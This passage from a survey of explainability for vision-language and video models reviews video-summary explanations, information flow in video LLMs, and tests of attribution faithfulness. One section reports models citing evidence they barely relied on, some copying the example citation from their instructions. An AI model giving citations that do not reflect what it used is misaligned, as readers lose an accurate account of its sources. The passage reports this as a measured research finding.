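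The results were better for objects in the fragments selected for the summary. On TVSum, τ was 0.772 without the top object and 0.996 without the bottom one, and the violation rate was 0.195. But these correlations cover only the frames in those fragments, so they aren't comparable with the others.

In a home video of children playing in leaves, the two versions gave partly different accounts. The explanation for the fragments that most influenced the summariser highlighted a truck and the children, and marked the yard as unimportant. The explanation for the fragments in the summary highlighted the yard as well as the truck and the children. Both could be correct, because an object can matter in one scene and not in another. But an editor who wants to know why the summary contains these scenes needs the second version, which explains the scores of the selected fragments. Even that is only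 a partial answer, because the summariser selects fragments that outscore others. It would be better to explain the difference between a selected fragment's score and that of the highest-scoring fragment left out.

### Turning the explanation into text

Eleftheriadis, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization*, added a written description to these explanations. They gave the top-ranked fragments to LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, and prompted it to describe the main objects and events in three sentences. Readers learn what the influential fragments show but not why they influenced the summariser, and any mistake LLaVA-OneVision makes becomes part of the explanation.

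To measure plausibility, they had the same model describe the summary, then took the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two descriptions. They used two embedding models, SBERT and SimCSE. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Explanation | Attention, SBERT | LIME, SBERT | Attention, SimCSE | LIME, SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumMe, top fragment | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.712 |
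| TVSum, top fragment | 0.535 | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.577 |
| TVSum, top three, described together | 0.617 | 0.588 | 0.624 | 0.589 |
| TVSum, top three, described separately and then condensed | 0.626 | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.629 |

With one fragment, explanations from LIME scored higher on plausibility, but explanations from attention were more faithful according to τ. With three fragments, attention scored higher on both. Eleftheriadis and colleagues conclude that the more faithful explanation is also more plausible when it is detailed enough. But their recommended method, describing the fragments separately, shrinks attention's lead to 0.004 or less, which is too little to support a general rule.

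A more basic problem is that no person rated any of these explanations, and the measure would give a perfect score to an "explanation" that simply returned the summary. In one video about beekeeping, the summary concentrated on the hive, while the most influential fragments mostly showed the beekeeper. The explanation scored low because of this mismatch, even though a viewer couldn't have learned about the beekeeper's influence from watching the summary.

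### What the summary leaves out

Inel, Tintarev and Aroyo (2020), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Explanations for Video Summaries*, did ask people, but about a different kind of explanation. Their displays help a viewer judge how well a summary represents the original video, but don't explain how the summariser made it. Viewers could reasonably want this help, because a ten-second summary of a storm report might show only the last area hit and leave them unaware of the others.

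In one study, researchers extracted people, places, organisations, events and visual labels from short news videos and their summaries, then displayed them in four ways. Participants watched a video and its summary and picked the displays they found most useful. The study collected 400 judgments from 69 people.

| Display | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Word cloud of the summary's concepts | 87 |
| Chart of the share of the video's concepts that the summary covers | 68 |
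| Word cloud of covered and missing concepts in different colours | 106 |
| The coloured word cloud and the chart together | 194 |

The winning display contains everything in the two above it, so its lead isn't very surprising. The chart's results are more informative. It ranked last when shown alone, but people used it when they had to compare two similar summaries. One participant, for example, noted that a summary covered 10% more of the concepts. The study recorded people's preferences and their reasons, but didn't measure whether the displays made their judgments more accurate. Most participants were crowd workers, while the intended users were archivists and media researchers.

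Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViSIL*, measure omissions with a fixed text instead of a list of concepts. A model first writes a detailed caption C of the full video V. A second model then scores that same caption twice, once with the video as input and once with only the summary Ṽ:

$$\text{information loss} = \log \frac{p(C \mid V)}{p(C \mid \tilde V)}$$

In practice, the loss is calculated from up to 20 keywords in the caption. If "rain" has a probability of 0.8 given the video and 0.2 given the summary, it adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the loss. A keyword that is equally likely either way adds nothing. The measure works for summaries made of text, still images or both. Using it to select summaries raised a model's accuracy on questions about the videos to 63%, compared with 56% for text-only summaries that were equally quick to process.

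A breakdown by keyword would show that the summary omitted the rain, but not whether the summariser failed to detect it or detected it and scored it as unimportant. Finding that out requires an explanation of the summariser itself.

### Good text, poor choice of frames

We might expect a model that summarizes a video well to also identify the moments that matter. *HAVEN* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested both abilities on videos from six existing datasets. Models wrote a summary, selected 15% of the frames as keyframes, or did both at once. The paper scored summaries with BERTScore, which measures how closely the text matches a reference summary. It scored keyframes with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected frames that are correct) and recall (the share of correct frames that are selected).

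| Model | Text alone (BERTScore) | Frames alone (F1) | Frames, when also writing (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo2.5 | 0.847 | 0.273 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.865 | 0.173 | 0.235 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.874 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.874 | 0.293 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4, given descriptions of the frames | 0.856 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

The text scores are nearly identical, while the frame scores are low and vary a lot. If 15% of frames are keyframes, choosing 15% at random gives an F1 of about 0.15, so Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 barely beat chance, though Shi and Zhang describe the frame scores as well above it.

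Qwen3-VL's apparent improvement when it also wrote a summary is probably not real either. Judging by its average precision of 0.204 and recall of 0.481, it selected about 35% of the frames, more than twice its allowance. Random selection at that rate would score about 0.21. Writing the summary and selecting frames together didn't reliably make the text and frames match better, and only VideoLLaMA3 improved on that measure.

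Low F1 scores partly reflect disagreement among people. In VideoXum, one person's selection matched the others' with an F1 of only 33.8%, and the best model that Lin and colleagues trained scored 23.5%. That model's text summaries scored close to people's on one standard measure and higher on another. The same pattern of near-human text scores and weaker frame selection had therefore already appeared in 2023. The text measures may partly explain this, because they give higher scores to familiar wording and barely separate good summaries from mediocre ones. HAVEN's reference texts also came from language models.

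Shi and Zhang suggest that good summaries may depend more on skill with language than on accurate visual understanding. They may be right, but their experiment can't show it, because selecting keyframes is a separate task with its own instructions. A model may be bad at reporting frame numbers and still use the right frames when it writes. A more direct test would keep the written summary fixed, hide different parts of the video and see which parts, when hidden, make each sentence less probable. Comparing those parts with the selected keyframes would show whether the two tasks rely on the same evidence.

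HAVEN also tests whether models can match summary sentences to the shots they describe. GPT-5.2, given images of the shots, reached an F1 of 0.510, while GPT-5.4, given written descriptions instead, reached 0.804. Matching sentences to descriptions is much easier, because a language model wrote the benchmark's sentences from those same descriptions.

### How events reach the words

Explaining a written summary of a video involves every problem of explaining captions, plus some that come from time. Neighbouring frames are often near-duplicates, so hiding one may change nothing. Words such as "then" and "again" depend on at least two moments. Tsigos and colleagues mention an early method by Bargal and colleagues (2018) that located the part of a video that led to a phrase in its caption. Most recent work instead studies how information flows inside the model, usually while it answers questions.

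*Map the Flow* includes the most relevant experiment on free text, which examined verbs in answers such as "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases". The researchers kept the text before each verb fixed and blocked attention between the video, the question, the earlier part of the answer and the position where the model predicts the verb. The video and the question had less direct influence on later verbs than on the first, while the influence of the earlier part of the answer grew. More of the video's influence also came indirectly, through words the model had already written.

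This is the "banana tree" problem with events instead of objects. The experiment covered only the first few verbs, so it is a guess that the trend continues over a whole paragraph. If it does, a map of direct influence would make the last sentences of a summary seem almost independent of the video. Methods that follow indirect paths, as VTRACE does for images, would then be a better fit.

The model has to combine information from several frames before it can write about an event. When *Map the Flow* blocked attention between frames in the first half of the layers, the model got wrong 18% to 61% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the task. Its free-text answers could also reverse, for example from "stand up" to "sit on a chair". The logit lens showed words for objects and places in the video tokens from very early layers, but words for change over time only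 from the middle layers on.

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, examined how Qwen2.5-VL determines the order of events in a video. Each visual token carries a label for its position in time, but reversing those labels lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 2%, while reversing the frames themselves lowered it by up to 15%. The order seems to come mainly from the fact that each frame can receive information only from earlier ones, so the last frame accumulates much of what happened before. When the question could receive information from only the last of four frames, the probability typically fell by less than 2%, compared with more than 8% for the first frame in multiple-choice questions. Shi and colleagues turned the captioning task into multiple choice and analysed a single output token, so the study doesn't show whether the same holds for a written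 paragraph.

*An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* seems to contradict both papers. Blocking attention between frames in every layer barely reduced the accuracy of the four models it tested, while blocking attention from the text to the video reduced it a lot. The choice of questions is a likely reason. *Map the Flow* used a benchmark designed so that a single frame isn't enough, and counted only questions the models had already answered correctly, so its figures could only fall. *An Empirical Study* used broader benchmarks, on which models kept 48% to 70% of their performance without access to the video. A list of ingredients and actions may be almost enough to summarize a cooking video, but summarizing a football match requires much more information about the order of events.

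Two further studies from 2026 look inside models that process video, though neither deals with generated text. *What, Where, and How* probes each layer for camera motion, simple physics and unusual events. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* traces how a 12-layer video model represents the outcome of an action, and finds that the MLPs in the model's middle layers are mainly responsible for combining the evidence.

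Because information builds up in later frames, a heat map of a video summary can point a viewer to the wrong moment even when its scores are correct for the tokens. For example, the tokens of the last frame may get the highest score for "runs", although the boy ran in the second frame and has stopped by the last. Hiding the pixels of each frame in turn before the video enters the model avoids this, because hiding the second frame also removes the information about running from the later tokens.

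## How to tell whether an explanation of generated text is right

No record exists of what a model relied on when it generated the word "cat", so researchers can't directly check a map that explains that word. Instead, they hide the highlighted patches and see whether the word becomes less likely, compare the map with an outline that a person drew, or ask people whether the map makes sense. A method can do well on any of these tests without being faithful to what the model relied on.

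Until early 2024, the usual test was to look at the result. Of the 55 publications that Kibria and colleagues reviewed, 37 appear under qualitative headings, such as whether an explanation seems intuitive or fits expert knowledge. Only three collected ratings or measured people's performance. The review lists 18 under faithfulness but defines the term loosely. Some compared the wording of an explanation with one that a person wrote, and the review describes just two that hid parts of the input in order of importance. None ran a randomisation test, which scrambles the model's weights and checks that the explanation changes, because one that stays the same can't depend on anything the model learned.

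### Predictable words dilute the score

Insertion and deletion scores do test the model itself. For generated text, researchers usually keep the response fixed and average over its tokens, including those, such as "ched", that hardly need the picture. Here are made-up probabilities for the cat caption:

| | A | cat | is | per | ched | on | a | banana | tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
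| Image visible | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Image removed | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Suppose a map correctly picks out the cat, and hiding the cat lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.05 without changing any other token's probability. The average over all nine tokens falls only from 0.73 to 0.64, while the average over just "cat", "per" and "banana" falls from 0.60 to 0.32. The geometric mean of all nine tokens also makes the drop easier to see, because it falls by 27% compared with 13% for the plain average.

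In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) tested a gradient-based method using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They removed up to 90% of the pixels, highest-ranked first, plotted perplexity relative to its original value, and measured the area under the curve. If removing pixels had no effect, the area would be 0.90. For LLaVA-1.5's answers to questions about photographs, all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93, so the test could hardly separate good maps from poor ones. When the model had to name what a picture showed, the scores ranged from 1.24 to 2.31. They also scored the correct answer instead of the model's own, so when the model was wrong, the test measured the evidence for an answer the model didn't give.

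One remedy is to score only the words that need the image, as Xing and colleagues did when they left out pieces of "Leonardo da Vinci". On questions about fine visual details, this improved the insertion score from 0.784 to 0.811 and the deletion score from 0.403 to 0.366, compared with scoring the whole answer. On another dataset it made almost no difference. The gains may be small because they had already discarded questions whose answers barely depended on the image.

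Selecting words also changes what the score measures. The score then shows where the image-dependent words came from, but not how much of the response they make up. Selection can also drop words that the image made less likely. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts tokens by whether adding noise to the image lowers, raises or barely changes their probability. If obscuring the image makes a hallucinated word more likely, Xing and colleagues' filter discards that word.

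Chen and colleagues, who developed EAGLE, object that choosing the wrong tokens distorts gradient-based maps. They say their own method is unaffected, even for words that come mostly from the language prior. That claim seems too strong. If the probability of "ched" varies only between 0.98 and 0.99, a search has almost no difference to measure, and small accidents of the masking could decide the ranking.

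### Damage done by the mask

When covering a region of an image with grey lowers a word's probability, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual look of the input, since models rarely see partly grey photographs in training.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, provide evidence on both sides. They attribute responses to passages of text, images, and single seconds of audio or video. Let ℓ be the average log probability of the tokens in the fixed response, T the method's top-ranked units and R an equal number of random units. Their main measure is

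$$\text{lift} = \bigl[\ell(\text{full input}) - \ell(\text{without } T)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell(\text{full input}) - \ell(\text{without } R)\bigr]$$

with the second bracket averaged over several random draws. When they hid a random passage by replacing every token with the same average vector, ℓ fell by 1.70, whichever passage it was. That cuts the typical token's probability to about 18% of its original value. With blank tokens, ℓ fell by only 0.03. The average vector was clearly doing the damage, so Yan and colleagues didn't use it for text.

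For audio and video, how the input was hidden made little difference. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding video gave a lift of 0.016 with black frames and 0.014 with average vectors. Hiding audio gave a lift of 0.069 with silence and 0.078 with average vectors. The objection is therefore serious for some ways of hiding an input and minor for others, and a researcher can check which applies by comparing two of them.

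With still images, the choice of empty image can change the score a lot. Xing and colleagues' method scored 0.811 on insertion with a blurred picture, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. Those gaps are larger than many of the differences between competing methods. Xing and colleagues prefer blur because it looks most like a natural photograph, but blur also removes less evidence, since a blurred banana is still yellow. In text-only models, *ICE* (2026) found that some of Llama 3.1's results dropped to a level it calls anti-faithful when retrieved text replaced the missing words.

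Using different fillers for different types of input can also distort a comparison. Yuan and colleagues blur image regions but replace prompt words with padding tokens. In their joint ranking of image regions and prompt words, a method could score better by putting prompt words first if padding in itself does more damage than blurring.

The lift subtracts the effect of random removals, but this corrects for general damage only if they are as disruptive as removing the top-ranked patches. Removing a photograph's top-ranked patches often leaves one large hole over an object, while removing random patches leaves many small holes, with most of each object still visible. A fairer control would use holes of the same shape in other places. Editing the object out, as in some tests of written explanations, avoids holes but has side effects of its own.

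### Better scores from a better search

EAGLE searches for almost exactly what insertion and deletion reward, so its scores partly depend on how well it searches. In July 2026, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, showed that a better starting point can raise such scores while using fewer model calls. A greedy search like EAGLE's can miss regions that matter only together. Their method, TRACE (unrelated to VTRACE), first looks for a good set:

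1. Draw 32 random sets of exactly eight regions. Score each set by the probability of the target output when only those regions are visible.
2. Keep the best seven sets, and make the regions that recur in them more likely to come up in the next draw.
3. Repeat for five rounds, which covers up to 160 sets, and keep the best one.
4. If the task needs a full ranking, order the regions within that set, keep enough of them to reach 80% of its score, and let the greedy search rank the rest.

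A second method, CoPAIR, merges the regions into larger groups and tries these one at a time and in pairs. The table shows how the results depended on the starting point. It covers 100 images that CLIP had classified correctly, each divided into 64 regions.

| Starting point | Total model calls | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy search alone) | 4,112 | 0.839 | 0.108 |
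| Random set | 3,691–3,742 | 0.825–0.827 | 0.129–0.143 |
| CoPAIR | 3,653 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| TRACE, 8 sets × 5 rounds | 3,550 | 0.841 | 0.138 |
| TRACE, 32 sets × 1 round | 3,589 | 0.846 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, 32 sets × 5 rounds | 3,733 | 0.872 | 0.120 |
| TRACE, 64 sets × 5 rounds | 3,921 | 0.873 | 0.122 |

Sampling more sets per round helped up to about 32, then made little difference. Deletion scores were worse than with the greedy search alone in every case, probably because the starting sets only had to be sufficient on their own.

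When TRACE looked for four regions instead of eight, the final insertion score was nearly the same (0.868), but on average the four regions had only 43% in common with the top four of the eight. Some of this difference could be chance, since the search is random and the comparison doesn't include two searches of the same size. Still, two explanations can score almost equally well while highlighting mostly different parts of a picture, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is the only right one.

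For vision-language models, Gu and colleagues tested only yes/no questions about objects, where the better start raised LLaVA-1.5's insertion score just slightly, from 0.9152 to 0.9165. They also used TRACE to correct wrong answers by applying a single mask of ten regions. This corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B (94%) and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-1.5 (96%). LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ reached 68–73%, even though they could try every cut-off in their rankings. But TRACE chose each mask because it made the right answer likely. If the same search could turn correct answers into wrong ones just as easily, the high success rate would mainly show that yes/no answers are easy to change.

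OmniTrace needs no extra model runs and can sometimes do nearly as well as hiding each unit in turn, which took 16 to 41 extra runs. It adds up the attention from a sentence's tokens to each unit over the last third of the layers. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it reached 77–96% of the lift from hiding units. On documents with MiniCPM-o 4.5, it reached only 23%. Training the weights of the attention heads raised this to 96%, but the training first requires many runs with hidden units.

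### Agreement with people's outlines

A map does better on pointing games and overlap scores when it highlights the object that the word names. But the model may also find useful evidence elsewhere in the image. If it recognises a pair of skis partly from the snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow. Shen adds that a map can score worse for following the model's hallucination, even though a faithful map should follow it.

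Yan and colleagues' results show how far the two goals can diverge. On long documents, they compared a simple method, which looks for units similar in meaning to the response, with two methods that hide parts of the input. AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a unit people marked as evidence above one they didn't mark.

| Method | Lift | Agreement with people (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 0.216 | 0.763 |
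| Hiding one unit at a time | 0.368 | 0.721 |
| ContextCite (hiding random combinations) | 0.389 | 0.743 |

Of the three methods, similarity agreed best with people, but the units it picked had the least effect on the model. The other two have an advantage on lift because they hide units in the same way as the test, but that doesn't explain why they agreed less with people.

Bousselham and colleagues defend outlines as a sanity check, since a map for a named object should normally highlight that object. This is reasonable if a poor score is treated as a reason to look closer, not as conclusive. Their overlap score is generous, though, because they try 20 thresholds for each map and keep the one that best fits the outline. Outlines also can't show whether a method overstates the image's influence on words that don't depend on it, so other researchers have used questions such as "What is 20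 + 30?".

The name of a measure can be misleading. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a paper on fact-checking short videos, calls its measure "evidence faithfulness". A verdict counts as faithful if at least one piece of evidence the model selected is also in the minimal set that people marked, so a system that selected all the evidence would score 100%.

### What people's ratings can establish

Xing and colleagues judged 100 examples by whether the answer was right and whether the highlighted region matched human intuition. Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, did well on counting questions, but its maps often highlighted regions that seemed wrong. The maps may have been inaccurate, or the model may have counted in a way that people wouldn't. Raters can't tell which, because they see only the map and the answer.

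Ratings can show whether readers understand a display, find it detailed enough or prefer it to another. But an average rating can hide disagreement, as it did in Cafagna and colleagues' study of sentence-level maps.

Asking people to predict the model's behaviour is more informative. A researcher could show them the map for the cat caption, ask what the model will write when the leaves are hidden, and then run the model to check. The correct answer comes from the model's output instead of someone's idea of a good explanation. People can still predict correctly without using the map, for instance by guessing from the picture, so the study needs a group that sees the picture without the map.

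### Supported claims and their causes

Many systems now cite evidence for what they write. A citation helps a reader check a claim, but it doesn't show why the model made it. Suppose a model describes a church's bell tower and cites the part of the photograph that shows it. The photograph supports the claim even if the model wrote "bell tower" only because the prompt named a famous church.

In *From Scenes to Elements*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, GranuRAG, for photographs of historic buildings in Macau. It detects parts of the building, matches them to a list of known elements, retrieves an expert description of each, and prompts a model to write only about those elements. With GPT-4o as the prompted model, this raised the descriptions' score from 52.7 to 75.4 out of 100, as judged by a panel of language models. They say every claim in the output traces back to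 a region of the photograph and a retrieved text. But only the prompt enforces this, so the model can still write from memory.

Checking whether citations support a generated sentence is laborious. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) splits each sentence into separate facts and tests whether the cited moments of audio or video support each one. In sentences with several citations, Gemini 3 Pro put them all at the end 71% of the time, so the reader has to work out which citation belongs to which fact.

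Fluency is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports a text's claims. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) tested models on writing reports from text and images. Many scored well on report quality but much worse on citing evidence and making supported claims.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models had used the evidence they cited. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite its sources, then hid either the cited units or the same number of units chosen by OmniTrace. Hiding OmniTrace's units had 3.1 times as much effect as hiding the cited ones on audio and 1.7 times as much on documents, with no clear difference on video. Of the 120 responses about audio that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also changed the answers, and accuracy on video questions fell from 72% to 55%. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the cited passages and video segments had more effect than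 hiding the ones OmniTrace chose. Whether a model used what it cited therefore has to be tested for each model and type of input. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) includes a similar test, which reruns the system with the cited evidence hidden and compares the result with hiding random uncited evidence.

Methods that read a model's internals can also end up measuring support. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) traces an answer to passages and images in a long document. It uses 90 labelled examples to select attention heads that focus on the right evidence, then averages their attention in a single pass. On 608 test questions, it did more than 20% better than several ways of prompting the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, for citations. It was also about seven times as fast and did about as well as GPT-5.4.

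These are good results for finding evidence, but they don't show what caused an answer. A language model wrote the test questions and answers from selected passages and images, which are treated as the correct attributions. Qwen3-VL-30B receives the finished answer as input, so the answer being explained isn't one it wrote. The method chooses attention heads by replacing the evidence and measuring how their attention changes, not whether the answer becomes less likely. A causal test would have the model write its own answer, then check whether hiding the selected passages lowers the probability of that same answer more than hiding other passages of the same length.
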